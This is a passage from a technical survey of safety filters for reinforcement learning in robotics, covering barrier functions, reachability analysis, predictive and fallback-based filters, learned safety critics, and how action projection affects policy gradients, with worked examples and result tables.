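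Kushwaha and Biron measured how far the predictions of $h$ were off on 2,000 steps that they had kept out of the fit. They took the 95th percentile of these errors as the margin $\rho$ and required

$$h(A z_t + B u_t) \ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(z_t) + \rho .$$

If the real next value of $h$ is at most $\rho$ below the prediction, it is at least $(1-\gamma)\,h(z_t)$, which keeps it non-negative.

This guarantee is probabilistic, covers a single step, and assumes that later errors come from the same distribution as the measured ones. Kushwaha and Biron point out that training breaks this assumption, because the policy visits different states as it improves. Even without such a shift, a 95% margin would fail at about 50 steps in an episode of 1,000. To keep the total risk at 2% for 1,000 steps and two barriers, each check may fail with a probability of only 0.001%. That would require about 100,000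 measured errors. With 2,000, the formula gives an infinite margin, which no action can satisfy.

They added the filter to soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm for continuous actions, and trained with three seeds per task. The table gives the percentage of time steps with a violation, and the average return.

| Task | Margin $\rho$ | Violations, SAC | Violations, with filter | Return, SAC | Return, with filter |
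|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole balancing | 0.0009 | 23.0 | 0 | 88.5 | 88.6 |
| Cart-pole tracking | 0.0009 | 35.0 | 0 | 95.6 | 97.0 |
| Quadrotor stabilisation | 0.0013 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 196.0 | 195.5 |
| Quadrotor tracking | 0.0013 | 12.5 | 0.4 | 195.8 | 170.6 |
| Walker | 0.698 | 77.8 | 37.0 | 3,803 | 2,607 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.782 | 97.9 | 82.8 | 7,741 | 2,290 |

The filter worked on the cart-pole and the quadrotor. The quadrotor had to stay above a minimum altitude, but thrust affects altitude only through acceleration, so the first barrier function gave the filter almost no influence. Adding vertical speed to the function made the action's effect on it about 40 times as strong. A simple reward penalty also worked on the tracking task, where the agent violated the altitude limit in 0.7% of steps and earned a higher return of 192.7.

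Two of Kushwaha and Biron's cart-pole results seem inconsistent, so the zero violation rates in their table need an independent check. The cart had to stay within 0.2 m of the centre, so the smaller of the two barrier values cannot exceed 0.2, but they report minimum values of 1.94 and 1.81. On the balancing task, their separate cost measure is 9.6 both with and without the filter, even though the violation rate is zero with the filter and 23% without it.

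Walker and HalfCheetah are simulated running robots with a speed limit. When their feet strike the ground, their speed changes too abruptly for the linear model, so the margins are hundreds of times larger. The barrier value (the limit minus the speed) fell to −7.8 for Walker and −18.8 for HalfCheetah and stayed far below zero throughout training. An adaptive penalty did much better on Walker, with 3.3% violations and a return of 2,801.

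Kushwaha and Biron say that the constraint was trivially satisfied once the robot was far above the limit, because the right-hand side became negative. Their numbers suggest instead that the constraint was too hard to satisfy. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $h = -7.8$, the right-hand side is $0.1 \cdot (-7.8) + 0.698 = -0.08$, so Walker would have to lose almost all its excess speed in one step, which its motors can hardly do. The slack variable absorbs the violation, and Kushwaha and Biron report frequent slack on both robots, which a trivial constraint would not need. The filter offered no guarantee under either explanation.

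A stricter setting did not help. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the filter overrode Walker's policy at 85% of steps and the return collapsed to about 26. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the program usually had no solution without slack, and the robot broke the limit at 84.5% of steps. Each of these results comes from a single run.

Kushwaha and Biron propose using the margin $\rho$ to predict, before training, whether a filter will work. Across their tasks, larger margins went with more violations, but they tested only four simulated machines, and the margins are in different units. A more direct check compares $\rho$ with what the actuators can do. At the edge of the safe set, the condition requires an action that raises the predicted $h$ to at least $\rho$ within one step. If the machine has no such action, the filter will need slack at the edge, where the guarantee matters most.

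## Finding a safe set when no formula for it is known

An error margin can protect a safe set only if someone has already described that set, which is hard to do for a complex robot. A humanoid robot with 29 joints has at least 58 state variables, one angle and one velocity per joint, and its ability to avoid a person depends on all of them and on the strength of every motor. Guerrier and colleagues list two obstacles to using barrier functions in learning. The functions are hard to construct, and nobody knows in advance how large the safe set could be.

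The four main ways to compute a safe set are to solve an equation on a grid of states, plan a path to safety at every time step, simulate a fallback policy, and train a neural network.

### Why most candidate functions fail

*How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So et al., 2023) distinguishes candidate barrier functions from valid ones. Under the sign convention used so far, a candidate is any function that is negative on every failure state, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. A valid function must also satisfy the barrier condition within the actuators' limits, and most candidates do not.

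As the braking car showed, distance alone does not account for speed, and adding a speed limit proportional to distance, $v \le p_1 d$, can require more braking than the machine can produce. If the machine has limited acceleration but no top speed, So and colleagues show that the only valid choice is $p_1 = 0$, which forbids any movement towards the obstacle. The highest speed from which the car can stop in time grows with the square root of its distance from the wall, so any proportional limit with $p_1 > 0$ is too high once the car is far enough away.

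### Reachability on a grid

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability starts from a margin $\ell(s)$ that is negative exactly on the failure set, and a distance is good enough for this purpose. The safety value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t) .$$

The maximal safe set consists of the states with $V(s) \ge 0$. For the car, $V = d - v^2/4$, which is the stopping-distance function from earlier. If $f(s,a)$ is the next state, the value satisfies the safety Bellman equation, given in this form in *CrossSafe* (2026):

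$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\Big\} .$$

The worst margin is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin that follows the best available action. Taking the minimum keeps many good steps from offsetting a bad one, which can happen in the Bellman equation for rewards because that equation sums them.

The grid method needs a model of the dynamics, the actuator limits and the margin. It sets $V = \ell$ at every grid point, then repeatedly replaces each value with the right-hand side of the equation until the values stop changing. This gives a table of the safety value and the safest action in each state. If the model includes a bounded disturbance, the value also takes the minimum over all disturbances, as in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A filter can switch to the safest action when $V$ approaches zero, or use $V$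 as the function $h$ in a quadratic program.

This is the only one of the four methods that tries to compute the maximal safe set directly, and its answer is correct up to the resolution of the grid and the accuracy of the model. But the grid quickly becomes too large. With 100 values per variable, the car needs 10,000 grid points and a quadrotor with ten state variables needs $10^{20}$. The method is impractical above about five state variables, according to So and colleagues.

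### Planning a path to safety

A predictive safety filter never computes the whole safe set. It checks at each step whether the machine could still get from its current state to a small region that is known to be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed such a filter for reinforcement learning, and a journal version followed in 2021. The engineer supplies a model, the limits on states and actions, and a terminal safe set with a controller that keeps the machine safe there. The filter then plans $N$ actions at once:

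$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - u_{\text{prop}} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i \in \mathbb{X},\quad u_i \in \mathbb{U},\quad x_N \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{term}} ,$$

where $x_0$ is the current state, $\mathbb{X}$ and $\mathbb{U}$ are the permitted states and actions, and $\mathcal{S}_{\text{term}}$ is the terminal set. Only the first action has to be close to the proposed one. The others exist to prove that a way out remains.

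1. If the program has a solution, the machine executes its first action, and the rest of the plan becomes the backup.
2. If it has none, the filter solves the program again with a shorter horizon that ends when the last successful plan would have ended. The remainder of that plan is always a solution.
3. If that plan runs out, the terminal controller takes over.

For the car, the terminal set contains the states in which it is stopped in front of the wall. When the car is 1.1 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, a filter with a horizon of eleven steps of 0.1 s changes a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² to braking at 1 m/s². The exact safe set would allow braking at 0.98 m/s². If the horizon were five steps, the car could stop within it only from speeds of up to 1 m/s, so the filter would limit it to that speed even 100 m from the wall.

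When the model is learned from data, Wabersich and Zeilinger surround the planned path with a tube that widens at each step to allow for model error, and they tighten the constraints by the width of the tube. This guarantees, with a chosen probability, that every state and action in a whole run stays within its limits. The guarantee is stronger than the intervals used by many Gaussian process filters, which each cover a single state. They demonstrated the method on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without overshooting, starting with a little data from near the hanging position.

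The filter has to solve a nonlinear program at every control step, and the program grows with the horizon and the number of actuators. The filter also depends heavily on the model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that minor deviations from the model can make it fail. They propose a second program with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the machine back to states from which the original program can be solved. They tested this approach on numerical examples.

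### Simulating a fallback policy

A single simulation can replace the search for a plan if a fallback policy already exists. The computer simulates the policy from the current state for a time $T$ and checks that the machine stays out of the failure set and ends in a base set, a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. This check yields the barrier function on which Yun and colleagues build their filter:

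$$h(s) = \min\Big\{\min_{0 \le t \le T} \ell(s_t),\ h_B(s_T)\Big\} ,$$

where $s_t$ is the simulated state after time $t$ and $h_B$ is non-negative on the base set. The fallback policy itself keeps the machine in the set $h \ge 0$. To get a constraint on the action, the computer also calculates how a small change in the starting state would shift each later point of the simulated path. This gives one linear constraint per point, so the filter still solves a quadratic program.

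The engineer only has to certify the base set, usually a small region around an equilibrium. The learned part of the fallback policy needs no certificate, because a poor policy only makes the safe set smaller by failing in simulation from more states. Yun and colleagues train this part with a reward of $\beta^N$ if the machine reaches the base set safely after $N$ steps and zero otherwise, where $\beta$ is slightly below 1. The policy therefore learns first to arrive safely and then to arrive quickly.

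They tested the method on a wheeled vehicle with three state variables and a simulated quadrotor with ten. Both had to follow a reference path that left the safe region. The quadrotor, for example, flew a vertical loop whose top was above a ceiling at 3 m. The learned fallback policy could recover from 84% of the relevant quadrotor states, compared with 60% for a policy designed by hand, and this carried over to the task:

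| Filter | Vehicle: sideways error (m) | Vehicle: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error (m) | Quadrotor: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned fallback policy | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 | 100% |
| Hand-designed fallback policy | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 | 97.8% | 1.99 | 100% |
| Conventional barrier function | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 | 100% |

Model predictive shielding also simulates a fallback policy, but when the check fails, it switches to that policy instead of projecting the action. In a separate study with a longer simulation time, the learned policy's safe set for the vehicle at one fixed speed covered 98.2% of the maximal safe set computed by reachability analysis.

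The computation needed to simulate one path grows polynomially with the number of state variables, whereas the computation for a grid grows exponentially. For a quadrotor, each decision took 0.62 ms with one safety constraint and 0.82 ms with three, which increased the number of inequalities in the quadratic program from 110 to 312. Simulating further ahead enlarges the safe set but adds constraints.

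The proof requires a deterministic model that matches the machine, and Yun and colleagues have not yet extended the method to uncertain dynamics or tested it on hardware. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out another source of excess caution. These filters usually check whether the fallback manoeuvre would succeed, even when the task policy would stay safe without it. For example, if a car is about to turn off before it reaches a wall, the filter still requires that the car be able to stop in front of the wall.

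### Training a neural barrier function

A neural network can store a barrier function for many more state variables than a grid. The direct approach samples states and penalises each violation of the definition. With $[z]_+ = \max(z, 0)$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{\text{unsafe } x} \big[\epsilon + h_\theta(x)\big]_+ + \sum_{\text{safe } x} \big[-h_\theta(x)\big]_+ + \sum_{\text{all } x} \big[-\dot h_\theta(x,\pi(x)) - \alpha h_\theta(x)\big]_+ .$$

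The first term of the loss pushes $h_\theta$ below $-\epsilon$ on unsafe states, and the second pushes it above zero on states labelled safe. The third penalises states where $h_\theta$ falls too fast under a given policy $\pi$. Training requires the dynamics, a policy and labelled states, and it produces an $h_\theta$ for use in the usual quadratic program.

The second term is difficult to use because someone has to label the safe states. Without it, a function that is negative everywhere can have zero loss on all the sampled states, although its safe set is empty. If the states labeled safe include some from which failure is unavoidable, no function can satisfy all three terms, and training may settle on a barrier that permits dangerous states. If too few states are labeled safe, the filter becomes too cautious. As So and colleagues note, reachability analysis could supply the right set,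 but it would also supply a barrier function, making the network unnecessary.

Their alternative is to learn the value of a fixed policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t) \quad \text{when the machine follows } \pi .$$

For any policy $\pi$, the lowest safety margin reached by following $\pi$ from a given state is provably a valid barrier function. A rollout filter recomputes this value at every step, but here a network learns it beforehand from stretches of simulated motion. The training target for the starting state of each stretch is the smaller of the lowest margin along the stretch and the network's own estimate for the last state, so nobody has to label safe states.

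The resulting safe set is at least as large as the set of states from which $\pi$ stays safe. To enlarge it, So and colleagues treat the filtered policy as the new $\pi$ and train again. For a point mass with limited acceleration, two rounds recovered almost the whole maximal safe set. They also applied the method to a simulated F-16 jet with 16 state variables and to two real quadcopters.

### Safety critics

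A function of the state alone can rank actions only with a model that predicts where each action leads. A safety critic $Q(s,a)$ needs no such model because it learns from recorded transitions to estimate the worst future margin after action $a$. Earlier critics, such as the one in the Unrolling Safety Layer, add up future costs, whereas critics based on reachability learn from the safety Bellman equation.

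That equation is a poor training target in its original form because it has false solutions. If no margin is lower than −100 m, the constant $V = -100$ m satisfies it in every state. Fisac and other researchers therefore introduced a discount factor in 2019, as *λ-Reachability* (2026) recounts:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\} .$$

This version has exactly one solution, which approaches the true safety value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For smaller $\gamma$, the solution overestimates safety. When the car is 0.9 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, the true value is −0.1 m. With steps of 0.1 s, the discounted value is −0.06 m for $\gamma = 0.99$ but +0.21 m for $\gamma = 0.9$, so a filter trained with $\gamma = 0.9$ would treat this state as safe even though a collision is unavoidable. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted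 Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted equation that keeps the boundary of the set in the right place. During training, So and colleagues also use discounting but gradually reduce it to zero.

Critics need a lot of data, and the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that networks can forget what they learned earlier. Both problems make it hard to guarantee safety when the agent can make only a few attempts.

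*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) trains a critic with ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, depending on its distance from danger, and a penalty of $1/(\gamma^t(1-\gamma))$ if it fails at time $t$. The penalty grows with time to cancel the discounting. With a fixed penalty of 100 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the critic could still give a score of up to about 73 to a state that leads to certain failure after 200 steps. With the growing penalty, the score of such a state is always negative, so a threshold of zero separates safe states from those that lead to certain failure. The filter executes the proposed action if its score is above the threshold and otherwise takes the action with the highest score.

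A trained critic is inaccurate, so the threshold needs tuning. In a simulated task in which a car steers around a round obstacle, a search produced a threshold of 67.38. With this threshold, all test episodes in ten runs were safe, compared with 1.7% for the unfiltered policy, but the average return fell from 46.4 to 7.1. The lower figure was still the highest return of any method that was always safe. The same critic kept safety rates between 98.8% and 100% when it filtered other task policies. On a real silicone limb whose simulator was off by about 15°, Sue and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 90. The limb stayed within its 30° limit, but the filter was very conservative.

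### Overriding with a fallback policy

Sue and colleagues override unsafe actions instead of projecting them to the nearest safe action. An override only has to judge the proposed action, without searching through the others, so it is easy to combine with a learned critic of any shape.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use an override with a fallback policy obtained from a simulator or from old data. They call this policy the prior. It is cautious and may perform poorly, but it can do the task to some extent. At step $t$, the proposed action $a_t$ goes ahead only if

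$$C_t + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t, a_t) < D .$$

Here $C_t$ is the discounted cost so far, $D$ is the budget for the episode, and $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes $a_t$ and then follows the prior. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 6. The filter allows a proposed action if its estimated discounted future cost is 3, but switches to the prior if the estimate is 5.

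The pessimism comes from an ensemble of neural networks that predict the dynamics. Where their predictions disagree, the estimate adds a cost, so the prior takes over early in unfamiliar situations. As the agent collects data, the disagreement shrinks and the filter intervenes less.

The task policy trains inside the learned model, where it can try risky behaviour without harming the machine. A simulated episode ends when the prior would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would still earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid interventions whenever it can earn more reward on its own than the prior would.

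Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy's expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. Because the budget limits only expected cost, a single run can still fail, and they leave constraints on individual states to future work. The proof assumes that, in every state, the prior's expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy, which is a strong requirement for a policy trained elsewhere.

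In five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the prior, the measured average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning. Wendl and colleagues then trained a small real race car, controlled 60 times a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car ended with roughly twice the prior's reward and stayed within the budget.

### A network that imitates the projection

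Projection with a learned critic is possible but slow, because the safe actions no longer have flat boundaries and the filter has to search for the nearest one. *FAITH*, published in October 2026, replaces the search with a network that has learned its results. The method trains three networks for safety:

- a critic $Q(s,a)$, trained on the discounted safety Bellman equation,
- a backup policy that looks for the action with the highest critic value,
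- a filter network that takes the state and the proposed action and outputs a correction.

With a safety margin $\delta$, the filter network learns to minimise

$$\lVert a_{\text{exec}} - a_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big[\delta - Q(s, a_{\text{exec}})\big]_+ .$$

If some action has a critic value of at least $\delta$ and $\lambda$ is large enough, the best answer is the projection. If no action qualifies, the second term favours the action with the least predicted harm, so the filter needs no separate recovery mode. Safety depends heavily on the weight $\lambda$. In a test with a point mass, every episode that started from a recoverable state stayed safe at the chosen maximum weight, but almost none did at a quarter of that weight.

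On a task in which a simulated car drives in a circle, the filter network kept all test episodes safe. A numerical search over 1,025 sampled actions with the same critic kept 96.9% of them safe and was 18 times slower. The search may have done worse because it relies on the critic's value for every sampled action, including actions unlike any in the training data.

The largest test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to keep every part of its body out of a protected region. The conventional filter in the table applies a barrier function to a simplified model of how the robot moves across the floor. It uses the setting that was safest when the robot was pushed.

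| | Unfiltered | Conventional filter | *FAITH* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking: safe episodes | 80.37% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| Walking: return | 2,428 | 2,094 | 2,365 |
| After a push: safe episodes | 21.53% | 84.52% | 85.45% |
| After a push: return | 123.2 | 115.5 | 80.0 |

While walking, the robot kept 97% of its unfiltered return and failed in about two of 4,096 episodes. After a push, the small difference in safety between the two filters could be due to chance, and *FAITH* had a much lower return because the robot often gave up its balance and fell away from the protected region. A real humanoid behaved the same way in demonstrations, which produced no safety statistics.

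### Proven safety, measured safety and failures in training

Given a suitable model, grid reachability and predictive filters do not require the machine to fail. The learned filters differ in what their proofs cover and in where the failures in their training data occur.

| Filter | What is proven | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Safety of every run, if the model is exact and the controller fast enough | In simulation, while the fallback policy learns |
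| So and colleagues | Validity of the exact value function, which the network only approximates | In simulated runs, which show where the value becomes negative |
| Sue and colleagues | Safety with the exact critic | In simulation, where each failure ends the episode |
| Wendl and colleagues | A limit on the expected cost of each episode, with high probability | In the learned model; on the real machine, costs within the budget |
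| *FAITH* | Nothing for the trained controller | In simulation; the replay buffer keeps unsafe transitions |

*FAITH* keeps unsafe experience by design. It also lets the backup policy control some training episodes, so that the critic is trained on the states that policy leads to. Without these episodes, average safety in the point-mass test fell from 100% to 84%, with large differences between runs. An agent that learned only on a real humanoid would have to fail physically to collect the unsafe experience.

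A clean test record is weaker evidence than a proof, even in simulation. Yun and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per task without a violation. If the episodes were independent, this alone would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.03%. Their proof rules out failures in the model, but neither the proof nor the tests show how a real quadrotor would behave. An implementation can also fall short of its theory. Model predictive shielding is designed to keep the vehicle safe at all times, but the vehicle left the lane in 2.2% of episodes when Yun and colleagues ran the method in discrete time steps.

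## How corrected actions distort the policy's gradient

When a safety filter intervenes, the reward depends on the executed action, but training can adjust only the proposed one. The designer must therefore decide which action the critic learns from and how the policy's update accounts for the correction. Neither decision affects safety, because the filter checks every action, but both affect how well the agent learns, as the OptLayer experiments showed.

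### Two places to put the filter

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs. The environment design treats the filter as part of the environment. The learning algorithm is unchanged. It proposes an action and receives a reward and the next state. The replay buffer stores the proposed action, and the critic learns the return from proposing an action that the filter then corrects. For a car 1.1 m from a wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s, proposing full acceleration therefore has the same value as proposing braking at 0.98 m/s², because the filter replaces the first with the second.

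In the policy design, the filter is the last layer of the policy network. The buffer stores the executed action, and the critic learns only about safe actions. The critic's training target includes the value of the next action, so the algorithm must filter that action too. To update the policy, the algorithm multiplies the critic's gradient by the filter's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the executed action with respect to the proposed one. The solver must therefore return derivatives as well as a solution. Yun and colleagues use this design, and their code differentiates the quadratic program and the simulated fallback path that supplies its constraints.

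| Design | Action in the buffer | Critic's input | Policy update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Proposed | Proposed | Critic's gradient at the proposed action |
| Policy | Executed | Executed | Critic's gradient at the executed action, times the Jacobian |
| Mixed | Executed | Executed | Critic's gradient at the proposed action |

Several studies have used the mixed design as their baseline, but it has a basic flaw. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* that the policy's update relies on the critic's gradient at unsafe proposals, where the critic has no training data.

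### One limit and one unsafe proposal

Suppose an action has two components, the safe actions are those with $u_1 \le 1$, and the policy proposes $(3, 0.5)$. The filter executes $(1, 0.5)$. Suppose also that the best action is $(0.6, 0.2)$ and that the value of an executed action is

$$Q(u) = -(u_1 - 0.6)^2 - (u_2 - 0.2)^2 .$$

At the executed action the gradient of $Q$ is $(-0.8, -0.6)$, so both components should decrease.

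In the policy design, the algorithm multiplies this gradient by the Jacobian of the projection, which is $\mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$. The first entry is zero because the executed $u_1$ stays at 1 whether the policy proposes 2.9, 3 or 3.1. The product is $(0, -0.6)$, so training improves $u_2$ but does not move the proposed $u_1$ from 3 back towards 0.6.

The environment design has no Jacobian, but an accurate critic has the same gradient at the proposed action, $(0, -0.6)$. The critic learns the value of the filtered action, $Q(\min(u_1, 1), u_2)$, which does not change with $u_1$ above the limit.

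In the mixed design, the result depends on how the critic extrapolates. If it continues the quadratic correctly, its slope in $u_1$ at the proposed action is −4.8, which pulls the proposal back, but if it extrapolates badly, the slope may push the proposal further out.

Markgraf and colleagues call the cause of the problem action aliasing, meaning that several unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action and so have identical outcomes. On a flat boundary, the proposals that share an executed action lie on a line perpendicular to the boundary. At a corner, they fill a wedge. If the example also had the limit $u_2 \le 1$, the filter would turn every proposal with both components above 1 into $(1, 1)$, and the gradient would vanish. For a slanted boundary, such as the one in the closed-form safety layer, the projection removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary and keeps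 the part along it.

A penalty of $w(u_1 - 1)^2$ for proposals above the limit produces a gradient that pushes $u_1$ back towards the safe set. At $u_1 = 3$ the penalty's slope is $2w(3 - 1) = 4w$. The slope shrinks as the proposal approaches the limit and reaches zero there. Once the proposal is inside the safe set, the critic's gradient can determine the update.

### The correct gradient of a filtered policy

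Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derived the gradient that a learning algorithm should use when a filter projects its actions. For a deterministic policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; M(s)\; \nabla_a Q(s, a)\,\big] \quad \text{at } a = a_{\text{exec}} ,$$

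where $J$ is the expected return and $Q$ the value function of the filtered policy. An update without the matrix $M$ generally follows a biased gradient. If the constraints are linear, then $M = N N^{\top}$, where the columns of $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors along the directions that the active constraints leave free. In the example only the second direction is free, so $N = (0, 1)^{\top}$ and $M = \mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$. If no constraint is active, $M$ is the identity matrix, and if the constraints block every direction, it is zero. The policy design includes $M$ automatically, because $M$ is the Jacobian of the projection.

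A curved boundary also changes the gradient's component along the edge. Suppose the safe actions form a disc of radius 1 and the policy proposes an action at distance 3 from its centre. If the proposal moves sideways by 0.3, the executed action moves only 0.1 along the edge. $M$ therefore divides the component along the edge by 3, in addition to removing the component across it. Training can improve a proposal more slowly when it lies further out.

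Leaving out $M$ would help in the example with the limit $u_1 \le 1$, because the full gradient $(-0.8, -0.6)$ would lower $u_1$. But if the best value of $u_1$ were 2, the gradient at the limit would point outwards, and each update would push the proposal further from the safe set without changing the executed action. All states share the network's weights, so these updates can also disturb the actions in other states.

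The correction removes the bias, but the correct derivative is still zero because the filtered policy's return is the same for $u_1 = 3$ and $u_1 = 2.9$. To move such a proposal, the designer has to change the objective or use an update that does not follow this gradient.

### Policies that choose actions at random

Many algorithms use a stochastic policy, which draws each action from a probability distribution. They raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage, meaning a better return than the policy's average in that state. Projection complicates this because it moves every unsafe sample to the boundary of the safe set. Executed actions concentrate there, and their distribution no longer has an ordinary probability density.

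Gros and colleagues show that the algorithm does not need this density. The following estimator is unbiased:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{prop}} \mid s)\; A(s, a_{\text{exec}})\,\big] .$$

The algorithm evaluates the log-probability at the sample it drew and the advantage $A$ at the action the machine executed. The proof replaces the projection with a smooth, invertible approximation so that the executed actions have a density. The factor that converts the density of the sampled actions into that of the executed actions does not depend on $\theta$, so it drops out of the gradient. The proof then takes the limit as the approximation approaches the true projection.

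Using the executed action in both places can cause serious errors. Suppose the first component of the action has a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the limit is 1. Almost every executed value is 1, where the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $(1 - 3)/1^2 = -2$. This derivative averages zero over the proposed samples, so a constant error in the estimated advantage has no effect on average. Over the executed values it averages about −2, so the same error would shift the mean at every update. This could be one reason the OptLayer agent that learned only from executed actions did so badly.

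Randomness also gives the policy some information about safe actions. With a standard deviation of 1, about 2.3% of the samples in this example fall below the limit, and the filter leaves them unchanged. If these samples have higher returns, training shifts the mean towards them. With a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 0.003% of samples fall below the limit, so this signal nearly disappears.

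The estimator also works with predictive filters, as long as any extra terms in the filter's objective do not depend on the policy's parameters. Gros and colleagues tested it only on one simulated system with two state variables, so their contribution is mainly mathematical.

They also found that projection suits Q-learning poorly. Q-learning has no separate policy network and takes the action with the highest learned value. The best safe action need not be the safe action closest to the best unrestricted one. Suppose the value function is

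$$Q(u) = -(u_1 - 3)^2 - (u_1 - 3)(u_2 - 0.5) - (u_2 - 0.5)^2$$

and the limit is again $u_1 \le 1$. The unrestricted optimum is $(3, 0.5)$, which the filter projects to $(1, 0.5)$ with a value of −4. The best safe action is $(1, 1.5)$, with a value of −3. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend maximising $Q$ directly over the safe actions instead of projecting afterwards.

### Equal optima and unequal learning

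The environment and policy designs have the same optimal value function, as Markgraf and colleagues prove for convex sets of safe actions. In both designs, the state leads to a proposed action, then to an executed action, and then to a new state and reward. The designs differ only in which of these steps belong to the policy and which to the environment. Any behaviour that is possible in one is possible in the other, because a policy in the environment design can propose the same safe action that the policy design would execute. However, the theorem is about optimal policies, and training with continuous actions rarely finds one.

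The two designs also learn identically for one group of algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) uses a stochastic policy and a critic $V(s)$ that estimates a state's value without taking an action as input. It calculates advantages from the observed rewards and these state values, so the action stored in the buffer doesn't affect the critic. With the estimator of Gros and colleagues, both designs therefore make the same updates if they start from the same weights.

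Algorithms with a deterministic policy and a critic $Q(s,a)$ behave differently. In the environment design, the critic becomes flat across the boundary, as in the example above. In the policy design, the Jacobian becomes rank-deficient, meaning it maps some directions to zero. The flat critic causes trouble only to the extent that it is accurate, since an imperfect network may still slope a little in the right direction. The Jacobian's zeros come from the geometry of the projection, so they do not depend on how well any network has learned.

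Markgraf and colleagues illustrated both problems with one fixed state of a simulated quadrotor. They trained a critic for each design and then updated an action 50 times. Without a filter, the action reached the optimum, which was safe. In the environment design, the action never entered the safe set, and even its projection missed the optimum. In the policy design, it also failed to improve in the direction across the boundary.

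*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists the effect of safety layers on policy gradients and convergence as an open problem. Markgraf and colleagues resolve part of it, but they leave out PPO and SAC, two of the most common algorithms, because the additional modifications in these algorithms would need separate derivations.

### Three ways to penalise corrections

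The usual remedy in the environment design is to subtract a penalty, $w\,\lVert a_{\text{prop}} - a_{\text{exec}} \rVert^2$, from the reward at each intervention, where the designer chooses the weight $w$. The critic then learns that larger corrections bring lower returns, which restores its slope outside the safe set. In earlier studies that Markgraf and colleagues cite, including one on real quadrotors, penalties that grow with the correction often worked better than constant ones.

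A reward penalty cannot fix the policy design, because its gradient would still pass through the filter's Jacobian, which removes exactly the direction in which the proposed action needs to move. The designer can instead add the squared correction directly to the policy's training loss, so its gradient reaches the proposed action without passing through the filter. Markgraf and colleagues call this a per-sample loss. It depends only on the current correction and can move a proposed action to the edge of the safe set but no further.

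They propose an alternative, a penalty critic, which is a second network that takes the proposed action and predicts the discounted sum of all future penalties. Training subtracts its gradient from the ordinary gradient, again without passing it through the filter. Unlike the per-sample loss, the penalty critic can distinguish two safe actions. Accelerating towards a wall may need no correction now but several in the next second, so the penalty critic favours slowing down earlier.

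### Experiments on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested the designs and remedies on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, steering a point robot past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They used A2C and twin delayed DDPG (TD3), a refined version of DDPG with a deterministic policy. For each combination, they did seven training runs and tried four penalty weights between 0.1 and 2. The table shows the average test returns for TD3, with the best weight for each remedy. Values closer to zero are better.

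| Task | Environment design | With reward penalty | Policy design | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the environment design did clearly better on three tasks, and the policy design did slightly better on the pendulum. Several training runs of the policy design did not converge. This fits the theory, since an imperfect critic can lessen the problem in the environment design, while the policy design always has the rank-deficient Jacobian.

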